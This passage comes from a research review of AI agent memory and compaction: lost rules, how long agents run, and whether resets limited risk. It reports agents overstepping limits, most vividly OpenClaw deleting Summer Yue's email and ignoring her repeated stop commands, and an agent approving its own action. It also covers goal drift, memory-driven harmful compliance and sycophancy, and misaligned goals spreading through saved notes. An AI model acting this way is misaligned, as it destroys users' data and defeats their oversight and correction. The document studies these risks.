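In both tests, rules kept disappearing, but more slowly than the model predicts. This could be because some rules are more easily lost than others. A later summary might also restore a rule that an earlier one left out, for instance if the agent's notes mention it.

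Differences between models also affect the ProgramBench average. Across all compactions, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules and never omitted all three. The average was 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, and 80% of GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted all three. The two GPT models also compacted more often and so wrote most of the late summaries, which explains some of the rise from 0.92 to 1.93. Depending on the model writing the summary, a rule may last through several compactions or be lost at the first.

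The test by Zerhoudi and colleagues is more informative about rules typed into a conversation than about the same rules in configuration files, which harnesses often reload after compaction. It is also unusually harsh, because no new work arrived between rounds and only about 3% of the original text was left at the end.

### Whether lost rules lead to broken ones

Chen and Ying and colleagues made sure the agent had a chance to break the rule. In ordinary work that chance may never come up, and an agent may also break a rule it can still see.

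In their main text, Salle and colleagues report that rule-breaking on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain how it started. Their detailed count supports this for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for the GPT models. Opus broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 rule-breaking runs, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. GPT-5.4 did so in only one of its 11 rule-breaking runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of its ten. In 15 of these 21 GPT runs, the first violation came after a summary that had dropped the relevant rule.

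That timing is weak evidence that dropping a rule leads agents to break it, because the GPT models dropped most rules at almost every compaction, so nearly any late violation would follow a dropped rule. Salle and colleagues compared rules that a summary had dropped with rules it had kept, leaving out runs that had already broken a rule before compacting. Agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a kept rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 26 violations involved the ban on internet access.

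The coding sessions were similarly inconclusive. Of the constraints that became relevant again after compaction, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). For process instructions alone, they violated 4 of the 7 dropped and 3 of the 19 kept. One would expect this gap if agents forget to pause for review, but seven dropped instructions are far too few to rely on.

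These small effects are compatible with the large ones in the controlled tests, because Chen's final request always called for the forbidden action. An agent rebuilding a file manager may have no reason to go online, and many users' instructions never become relevant again. Ask-first rules probably fall between these cases. "Ask before deploying" matters only if the agent gets as far as deploying, while "check with me after each step" applies all the time, so an agent that loses it will soon continue when it should have stopped to check.

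### Putting the rules back

The most direct remedy is to keep rules out of the summary. In Chen's version, the harness stores each rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations from 30% to 0% across all seven models. It also didn't make agents needlessly cautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was left in an uncompacted history.

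To identify the rules that should survive compaction, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness placed after the summary. The list included 90–95% of the inserted rules, compared with 1–12% for ordinary compaction, and agents chose the compliant action in 93–96% of test questions. Asking the summariser to preserve every lasting instruction helped much less, raising retention in chat histories from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another.

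With the rule in an uncompacted history of 100,000 tokens, the same agent model chose the compliant action only 59–71% of the time. Without any rule, it did so about half the time, as expected by chance with two options. So a compacted context with the rule reinserted worked better than the full history, probably because the reinserted rule comes just before the next request, while the original is followed by everything that has happened since. A rule may have little influence on the agent even if it is still in a nearly full context window.

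Reinserting the rule doesn't correct a summary that misdescribes the task. In the inbox test, Wang and colleagues repeated "don't act until I tell you to" in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. In one, it wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Some summaries had turned the request to suggest deletions into a plan to delete. Min and Chen found the same kind of error in OpenClaw's summaries. Of the 35 failed runs they traced, 15 followed an entry that had changed the meaning of the user's request.

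Automatic extraction can also miss rules. In Wang and colleagues' test, it did worst on rules about actions, such as waiting for approval, though it still caught 88% of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a model recognised nearly every rule phrased as a command but only 62% of those phrased as statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". A user who says "I always review changes before they go live" could reasonably expect the agent to treat that statement as a rule too.

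The procedure that Wang and colleagues describe adds new rules to the list but has no step for deleting those the user has withdrawn. If the user says "wait for my approval" and later "go ahead with the rest", the harness may keep reinserting the first instruction after a summary has replaced the second. The agent would then stop to ask for permission it already has.

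## Records of how long agents run and what stops them

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code is the most direct record of how long an agent runs in ordinary use, where people choose the task, watch as closely as they like and step in when they want to.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic timed each run, which its study calls a "turn", from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

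It then declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that new users changed the mix as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The newsletter Latent Space read the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

The earlier rise was smooth across model releases. If better models had been the main cause, we would expect a jump with each release, so Anthropic concludes that existing models could already work for longer than people let them. Its possible explanations are growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and steady improvements to the product. The smooth rise is also evidence against any single improvement in memory as the main cause, but people may take weeks to change their habits after a new feature arrives, which would also produce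 a smooth curve.

Run times don't show how often a context window filled, because text builds up across all the runs in a session. If the agent in the running example takes 32 seconds per step, it reaches its 90% threshold after 85 steps, or about 45 minutes of work. This is true whether the work is one 45-minute run or 60 runs of 45 seconds, and in the second case the harness compacts during a run of ordinary length.

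These run times come only from interactive sessions with a single product, which is used overwhelmingly for programming. They presumably leave out agents that a script starts and nobody watches, which may well run longest. Anthropic also analysed nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies build on its models, but it couldn't measure how long those agents ran because it can't reliably link their separate requests into sessions.

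### Why Claude stopped and why users interrupted it

Anthropic also had Claude work out the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed runs and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped itself | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply technical details that Claude lacked, or to correct it | 32% |
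| To collect test results or diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was too slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Neither list includes a full context window, as expected, because the product compacts automatically instead of stopping when the window fills. The study doesn't compare these results with a period when full windows did stop the agent, so it can't show how often that happened.

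The lists are also incomplete, according to a footnote in the study. If the categories don't overlap, they account for 92% of Claude's stops and only 68% of the interruptions. The first list omits "the task is finished", which the study includes among the ways a run ends, so the list evidently covers only pauses in which Claude needed something from the user.

Context limits could also contribute to some of the listed reasons. A user who interrupts to supply missing context may be repeating something that a summary left out. A pause for compaction may look like a hang. Anthropic's categories can't separate these cases from ordinary misunderstandings and slow tools.

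The study does show clearly how much depends on the user and the task. New users let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic warns against reading too much into this, since some of those questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

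At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent needed less help or that people checked less. The doubled success rate favours the first explanation, but Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded.

### Newer figures from OpenAI and Google

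A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. Its main subject is how well people without coding experience can direct the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude did about 80% of the execution, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), an engineer's guide to supervising agents.

OpenAI has published more about total running time. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June the top 1% of Codex users inside the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work per day, which requires at least three agents running at once for part of the day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, reports that the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for each workday of human labour. By October, agent use had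 reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

At eight hours to a workday, 5.7 agent-workdays is about 46 hours, or an average of 1.9 agents running day and night for each researcher. Infobae also reports that two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once at their busiest, so much of the growth probably came from running more agents in parallel. The totals show how much work people delegate, but almost nothing about how long one agent works before it stops. The 46 hours could be four runs of 11 or 12 hours each, or several hundred runs of a few minutes.

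OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of tasks agents finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not account for all of the rise.

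Doubling the length of the task lowered success from 46% to 35%. Under a constant risk of failure per minute, it would have fallen to 21% (0.46 squared). The most likely explanation for the smaller drop, as with METR's time horizons, is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Researchers may also delegate a long task only when it looks well suited to an agent. The kind of work made a bigger difference than the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives further rates from the same report, including 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. If losing track of long work were the main obstacle,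 length should matter more. But the categories probably also differ in typical length, and the published figures don't separate the effect of length from that of the kind of work.

OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September. The report doesn't break down the interventions by cause, so they could have been corrections, new ideas or reminders of something the agent had lost.

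In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 essay, Naam used data from OpenAI and from Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon to estimate the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. Measured by how long the work would take a human, the estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, the latter after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Both are dozens of times shorter than extrapolations from METR's benchmark suggest. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which is plausible, since a researcher's request rarely comes with a complete specification and an automatic test. None of the data shows what part, if any, memory played.

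Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, a Turkish news report on the Argon safety report, says that by Google's own figures, 11.9% of code changes in September 2026 were made with very little human intervention, although AI was writing more than 75% of the code. So people were still directing the work that produced most of Google's AI-written code.

Google DeepMind also limits its staff's agents through blunt usage quotas, according to a speaker quoted in a talk summary by AI Engineer (2026). The heaviest users eventually have to stop. When a quota stops an agent, even a perfect memory would not have let it run longer.

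### Stopping early with time and money left

Agents on PaperBench tend to stop long before their time runs out, so Salle and colleagues' runs included messages telling the agent to continue. The harness was compacting the context and the agent could carry on once told to, so a full context window can't have been what stopped it.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and API credit, and six days to write papers of their own. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day. They finished hours before the deadline with more than half of the API budget unspent, although they could monitor their spending and had been encouraged to use the whole budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers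 and rejected both.

Part of the problem was that the agents stopped too soon, and part was that they didn't know what else to try. When their own AI reviewers raised serious problems, the agents mostly added caveats to existing findings instead of starting on something new. They also ignored explicit rules on exploration time and paper length. They may have lost some of those rules in compaction over the six days, but Kirgis and colleagues describe the problem as poor judgement and poor awareness of resources. Two runs are too few to tell these explanations apart.

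Training affects when a model writes its final message. Anthropic deliberately creates some stops by training Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Training for long runs can have the opposite effect. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction in their environment, whereas a model designed to work for very long periods often kept trying. A developer could lengthen or shorten runs a great deal without changing the context window. It is therefore hard to attribute newer models' longer runs to memory, because developers have been changing training and memory at the same time.

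Training gives a model a tendency to stop, but what is in the context affects how soon it does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "context anxiety", and in the search experiments by Xia and colleagues, shortening GLM-4.7's history reduced early stopping far more than telling it to keep going. So even an agent that stops with most of its window free may have stopped partly because of what the window contained.

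The repeated tests on PaperBench showed that forcing an agent to continue doesn't guarantee progress. The extra time helps only if the agent can tell what remains to be done.

### Features that keep an agent going

Products now offer the same kind of push as a feature. Osmani lists Claude Code's `/goal`, `/loop` and `/schedule` commands and Codex's Goal mode as tools for work that should end only when some condition is met. In Goal mode, the agent repeats a cycle of planning, acting, testing and reviewing until the result meets the success criteria. Google DeepMind similarly shows a game that Gemini 3.8 Flash built from a simple prompt with a "looping instruction" in Antigravity, Google's coding tool.

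With these features, the model no longer decides when to stop, or at least its decision is checked against a test. If the goal is to get a page to load in under a second, for example, measuring the load time shows whether the agent has finished. Osmani advises against vague goals like improving the user experience because no automatic check could show that the agent had reached them. An agent with a goal it can't reach will run until it hits a limit on time or money, if the user has set one.

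Other features remove stops where an agent would wait for a person. Codex's Auto-review passes some approval decisions to a separate reviewing agent, so the user no longer has to answer each request. At the far end of Osmani's scale, a managing agent starts when a new issue arrives, assigns work, retries failed tasks and contacts a person only for exceptions.

Restarts make run length harder to measure. If a harness restarts an agent 20 times without human input, an observer could count one long run or 20 short ones. Counting one run is better for studying oversight, because it measures how long the agent worked without human involvement. For studying memory, it is better to count 20, particularly if each restart begins with an empty context.

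### Reports of very long runs

Reports of the longest runs come mainly from companies describing their own products. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti of Cognition describes using Claude Fable 5 in Devin, Cognition's AI software engineer. Alberti says that earlier models could stay on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour" before they drifted. Alberti asked Fable 5 not to stop until morning, went to bed, and woke to find that it had worked for eight hours and made real progress. On the product page for Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5, Anthropic describes engineering work that lasts for days.

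If Alberti's agent had worked at the pace assumed earlier, with a step every 32 seconds and 2,000 tokens per step, it would have produced about 1.8 million tokens overnight. With a million-token window and a 90% threshold, it would have had to compact twice. An agent that spends much of the night waiting for builds and tests would produce far fewer tokens. The story doesn't give the number of steps, tokens or compactions, so it can't show whether better memory made the difference. Alberti also mentions that the model coped better with noisy logs and that, before starting one migration, it stated the conditions it had to preserve and then kept to them. These are improvements in handling a messy context, not in continuing after it fills up. Alberti had also told the agent not to stop, an instruction that an earlier model may never have received.

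OpenAI's summary of a talk on Codex describes a run of about 12 hours in which the agent investigated other projects' code, tested assumptions about software versions and kept updating a plan file. People could follow the work in this file and the agent could reread it, much like the notes in Anthropic's long-running harness. In an earlier project, Codex worked for seven hours on a change of about 500 lines, iterating on tests over more than 200 turns. If a "turn" means one step, each took at most about two minutes on average. If it means what it does in OpenAI's documentation, each turn began with a new message, so the seven hours were not a single run.

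Such accounts show that a run of eight or 12 hours can produce useful work, but not how often, because people don't usually publish the runs in which an agent spent eight hours on the wrong problem. If an engineer left an agent running on 20 nights and got good work on three of them, a company could publish an accurate and impressive account of any of the three. Osmani proposes that teams track the longest unattended run whose work they accepted, together with the rate of rework. This is a better statistic, but it would still need the number of attempts next to it. The two six-day research runs are valuable partly because Kirgis and colleagues published them as failures and examined the logs.

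Large teams of agents can add up to even longer working times. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The 88 hours is the length of the project and doesn't show how long each agent worked. If every agent worked the whole time, the total was 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century. If each worked for half an hour, the total was 5,000 agent-hours, with an average of 57 agents running at once. An agent that works for half an hour may never need to compact, as long as the project's results are stored where the next agent can find them. Mathematics is well suited to this because a later agent can build on a computer-checked step without knowing how an earlier one found it.

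### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

Published failures are also selected, in their case for being alarming. The best-known one involving compaction happened to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. Yue had been testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work around the clock, on a small trial inbox, where it behaved well. In February 2026, Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in a real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

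The agent began running commands to search the inbox and delete messages, according to Willison (2026), who reproduced Yue's posts and described a screenshot of the conversation. One command was labelled in a comment as a "nuclear option" and would delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on, at 6:01 told the agent not to do that, at 6:02 told it to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, with comments about getting all the remaining old messages and looping until it had cleared them. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

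Yue said that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost the original instruction as a result. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also relies on Yue's account. It qualifies its description with "reportedly" and "Yue said", and the only source it lists is a Business Insider report. Neither the posts nor the database entry includes the summary that the agent worked from. Without it, an outsider can't rule out that the instruction survived and the agent disregarded it, or that the summary changed the instruction from a request for suggestions into a plan to delete.

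The account is still plausible. When Wang and colleagues staged a similar situation with another model, nearly all the deletions followed summaries that had left out the rule. Yue's comparison with the trial inbox also supports the account, since the agent followed the same kind of instruction when the inbox was small and broke it when the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. But the inboxes also differed in content, and a longer context can make an agent less likely to follow a rule that is still present.

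Losing the first instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later commands, which were new messages sent while it was deleting. OpenClaw may have held them back until the run ended, so that the model never saw them in time, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. The screenshot doesn't show which happened, because it includes what Yue sent but not what the harness put in the model's prompt. Either way, restoring the original instruction after compaction might have prevented the deletions, but it would not have given Yue a working way to stop them from a phone.

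## Whether forgetting acted as a safeguard

The claim that a full context window was a safeguard, and that better memory removes it, depends on four premises:

1. A full context window ended runs.
2. When a run ended for this reason, control returned to the user.
3. The user then had a real chance to notice mistakes and correct the agent.
4. Better memory takes away that chance without putting anything in its place.

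### How often a full window returned control

Some agents, such as early Codex, stopped when their context window filled up. Other products silently dropped the oldest text instead, without returning control to the user.

Even when a full window did stop the agent, the user of an interactive session had usually regained control many times before that. The agent in the running example takes 32 seconds per step and fills a 200,000-token window after 95 steps, or about 51 minutes of work. If each run lasts 45 seconds, the median in Anthropic's usage study, the window fills during the 68th run. By then the user has had 67 chances to check the work, so the stop caused by the full window adds little protection.

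The stops would matter more for an agent that works alone for eight hours and takes 900 steps. If it started fresh after each stop, it would stop nine times with a 200,000-token window and once with a million-token window. The larger window would remove eight of the nine stops without any compaction, so if losing the stops is a reason to object to better memory, it is equally a reason to object to larger windows.

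But probably few agents worked alone for that long when a full context window still stopped them. Silas Alberti of Cognition recalled that earlier models drifted off task within an hour at most. Most of the nine stops are hypothetical ones that today's agents would make under the old limits, so users did not lose stops they had once had.

The timing of these stops also had little to do with risk, because a context window fills as the agent reads and writes text. An agent could delete a database in its third step, with only 16,000 tokens in its context, while another could run out of room reading harmless log files.

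### What the user gets from a stop

A stop helps only if it prompts someone to look at the work, and stops differ a lot in this respect.

| Event | Does the agent stop? | What the user receives | Does it prompt a review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for approval | Yes | A specific proposed action | Yes, unless the user approves by habit |
| The agent reports that it has finished | Yes | An account of the work | Often, because the user wants the result |
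| The request fails because the window is full | Yes | An error message and unfinished work | Only if the user checks before restarting |
| The program crashes or loses its connection | Yes | Possibly nothing | Only if the user notices, and not if a script restarts the agent |
| The harness silently drops old text | No | Nothing | No |
| The harness compacts automatically | No | Nothing that needs an answer | No |

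When an agent is cut off because its context window is full, it can't explain what it has done. A careful user would check the changed files before going on, while a hurried one would open a new session and tell the agent to continue. It is unknown how common each response was.

Suppose 30% of users review the work at a stop, and a review catches a given mistake half the time. One stop then catches 15% of mistakes. The nine stops in the overnight example would together catch 77% if they were independent chances. But people have habits, and if the same 30% of users review every time while the rest never do, nine stops catch only about 30%.

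Starting a new session had one advantage over compaction. The user had to explain the task again, so the model got the goal and the rules in the user's own words rather than in a summary written by the model. But the user could forget a rule, especially one added halfway through the old session.

Forgetting could protect the user only by making the agent stop. An agent that loses text and keeps working may lose the instruction to ask before acting, as perhaps happened when OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email. Better memory can therefore add stops, by preserving such instructions, as well as remove them.

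Whether anything has replaced the lost stops depends on how people use the agent. A user at the keyboard still gets questions and approval requests and can interrupt at any time, but one who gives the agent a goal and leaves it running overnight has none of these checks unless they set one up in advance. The fourth premise is therefore much more plausible for unattended work than for interactive sessions.

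### Resets as a limit on what an agent can accumulate

A stronger version of the argument holds even if the user reviews nothing. A new session without saved memory starts from the trained model and a fresh prompt, which is close to what developers tested before release. If the agent misunderstood something in the last session, or another party talked it into something, the effect doesn't carry over. With persistent memory, the agent's behaviour after 500 sessions may depend on what happened in any of them. On this view, resets were useful because they limited how far an agent could move from its tested starting point, as well as how long it ran.

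Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that a new belief can change how an agent applies its values even if the values stay the same. For example, an agent that aims to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people. If it saved that conclusion, it would apply the same values very differently in later sessions. Most memories, such as which folder a report belongs in, have no such effect, but Herd doubts that developers can neatly separate the lessons that shift an agent's values from those that make it more useful. An agent that reflects on its values and saves the results might also settle on a more coherent set, which could be better or worse than the original.

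When writing this, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. Memory tools now let agents choose what to save, so the argument applies to current products, though it doesn't show how often a saved belief matters in this way.

Alex Mallen's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research, 2025) considers many copies of a model sharing a memory. An agent whose values include wanting to influence the future has a reason to spread those values by leaving notes for later copies, while most other values give an agent no particular reason to pass them on. Values that include this desire could therefore become common even if they were very rare at release.

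Clearing shared memory regularly would make it less likely to contain a harmful note. Suppose one session in 1,000 saves such a note, and later agents neither correct nor delete it. If nobody ever clears the memory, there is a 63% chance that it contains at least one harmful note after 1,000 sessions. If the developer clears it every 50 sessions, the chance never rises above 5%. Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example at the time.

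The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* applies similar reasoning to tests before release. Developers can put a new model through thousands of scenarios, but they can't easily reproduce the memory it will have after months of use. They might generate a synthetic memory of the same size, but the long chain of events behind a real one would be hard to imitate. Tests before release would then reveal less about the agent people use. Retesting at intervals would help, but it would be expensive.

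Episodic memory, an agent's record of particular events it took part in, adds to this difficulty. Suppose an agent remembers skipping the tests before a release that went well, but never learned that a colleague had run them. It might skip them again when nobody else is checking. The memory is accurate but incomplete, and a developer could hardly have predicted before releasing the agent that it would acquire this memory.

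*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats these risks as much more severe if what the agent learns is opaque and can move the agent arbitrarily far from the tested model, as might happen with changes to the model's weights. If the memory is text and its influence is limited, people can read it, delete a bad entry or go back to an earlier version. The essay expresses cautious optimism that tests before release will be good enough in that case. Most of the products described earlier store their memories as text, though part of Codex's compacted history is encrypted.

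Readable memory can improve oversight. A monitor can compare an agent's saved beliefs with its actions, and an agent can explain its work better if it has a record of it. *Memory Should Make Agents Accountable*, a 2026 blog post, makes a similar case but adds that "forgetting is also a safety feature". It recommends an explicit policy of keeping approved decisions and hard constraints and discarding things like casual phrasing and temporary frustration. An agent that starts afresh each time loses both any bad conclusions it reached and the corrections people gave it.

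The idea of separating an AI system's tasks from its learning is older than today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed building advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded purpose, scope and budget. Competition would push these services to deliver results in limited time. Because digital systems have distinct physical memory, developers can separate the performance of a task from cumulative learning. Drexler still wanted systems to learn, but expected developers to combine experience from many deployments and train improved versions centrally.

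This resembles the reset argument in that each task starts from a known state. But developers choose Drexler's limits to suit the task, while a full context window stopped the agent wherever it was in its work. Drexler's approach also keeps what systems learn, which a reset discards, and lets people test it before it affects the next task.

### Whether a long context shifts an agent's goals

If resets kept agents close to their tested behaviour, agents with long histories should tend to move away from it. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the fund. Emails and news articles then pushed the agent towards a conflicting goal, such as profit, without directly telling it to switch. The goals required different stocks, so the agent's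 trades showed which goal it was following.

The drift score is the drop in the share of its available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, compared with a run without such pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. After 30 steps with a plainly worded goal, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent that the stated goal was its only one, significantly reduced drift for every model.

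In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. Agents drifted more after a longer profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, it went back to buying low-emission stocks, though under the hardest conditions it didn't always sell all the stocks it still held from the profit phase.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether the length of the history or its content caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most agents drifted much less. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's side of the conversation with random strings, drift increased with the number of such exchanges. This suggests that agents imitate the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

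Newer models do better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models that included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model held to the profit goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations, except GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison.

But several of the same models drifted when they took over a 30-step history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning mostly continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably recovered. In a second simulation, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after a similar takeover. So the effect depends on the task as well as the model, and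 all of these models are now old.

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps, leaving the history in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept to the old goal. With extended reasoning, Claude usually switched. For some models, then, correcting an agent in the middle of a long session may be less effective than starting a new session with the right goal. This supports the reset argument, though no message pointed out the change to the system prompt, and a user would normally say that the goal had changed.

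Similar problems occur in coding. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes agents in OpenCode that had to add features while obeying a constraint in their system prompt. The agents sometimes abandoned the constraint, and accumulated context was one of three factors, along with the model's values and pressure from its surroundings.

*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in conversations of many turns, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level. The argument for resets would be much stronger if drift kept growing throughout the session. In a simplified version of this process, each turn adds a fixed amount of drift, *a*, and corrects a fraction *b* of the existing drift, so drift settles at *a*/*b*. If each turn adds 0.02 and corrects 10%, drift never exceeds 0.2, however long the conversation lasts. A reset would remove drift for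 a while, but regular reminders could keep it lower without deleting the agent's work.

Models can also change their opinions after reading or discussing something. For *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something else to do and then asked again. They also set tasks in which the choice of tool implied an opinion. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated views and 40.6% of its tool choices. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%.

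Results from ordinary work are more relevant here than results from debates, because a debate is meant to change the other side's mind. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated views on political questions. Six models that did their own research changed 1.7% to 10.8% of their stated views and 8.1% to 24.7% of their choices. Some answers would presumably change if the same question were asked twice, and a change may be an improvement if the model has read something informative. These experiments show that context influences a model's judgement, but not that forgetting the context would improve that judgement.

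### Whether saved memory changes behaviour

The evidence on persistent memory is more worrying in one respect, because even memories of harmless work can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models save lessons from ordinary web and household tasks, then gave the agents harmful requests with those lessons available in memory. The models' weights did not change. (The first author isn't the Zhao who studied the risk of failure within tasks.)

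All seven models carried out more harmful requests with memory than without it, on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, which tests agents that use a web browser, the rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, including a rise from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the lessons in memory, which explained how to get things done but rarely when to refuse. The more lessons GPT-4o received at once, the more often it behaved unsafely.

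They also tested whether the longer prompt was to blame by replacing the lessons, for five models, with extra instructions of the same length. On BrowserART, the rate of harmful actions stayed within three points of its original level, whereas lessons that the agent had collected as it worked raised it by 5 to 16 points. A growing store of lessons could therefore increase harmful actions in a way that a larger context window wouldn't by itself.

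When the memory also contained examples of refusing harmful requests, the agents behaved more safely but refused harmless requests more often.

Memories about the user can also make agents more sycophantic, meaning that they favour the user's existing beliefs over an objective assessment. An agent might treat something a user once believed as a preference to satisfy, even when the current task calls for a balanced answer. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), agents gave sycophantic answers in 19.3% of cases without memory and in about 37.5% to 44.9% with it. Memory also led to more errors in tool calls.

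Das, Tay and colleagues tested the kind of spread that Mallen described in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026). Each of their 20 scenarios had two sessions. In the first, a prompt gave the agent an unwanted goal, or values that might lead to one, but the agent couldn't yet act on it. In the second, an agent with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task could read the first agent's saved notes. They counted a run as successful if the first agent saved the goal and the second acted on it.

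This happened in 58% of runs when the first prompt stated the goal and in 18% when it described only values. It never happened when the first agent had an ordinary prompt, even though that agent could save anything. Memory carried a bad goal from one session to the next, but there is no sign in this experiment that it created one.

These experiments point to two different risks. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of harmless tasks made agents less cautious. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, the first agent's prompt caused the problem, and persistent memory allowed it to outlast the session. Resets would reduce both risks. How much they would reduce the second in practice depends on how often agents develop such goals without a prompt designed to produce them, which this experiment doesn't measure.

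Longer tests showed that bad notes can last, but that later agents can correct them. Das and colleagues placed up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the one that acted on its note. In five of the eight tests where the memory grew substantially, the note remained about as effective as before. In another, an agent in one of the intervening sessions recognised the note as malicious and saved a warning in memory, and later agents stopped following the note.

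### Deliberate stopping points

Any protection that full context windows may have given users was accidental. Developers can provide the same benefits deliberately, and can choose when the agent stops and what the user sees. Several methods can do this, each restoring a different benefit that a full window or a reset may have provided.

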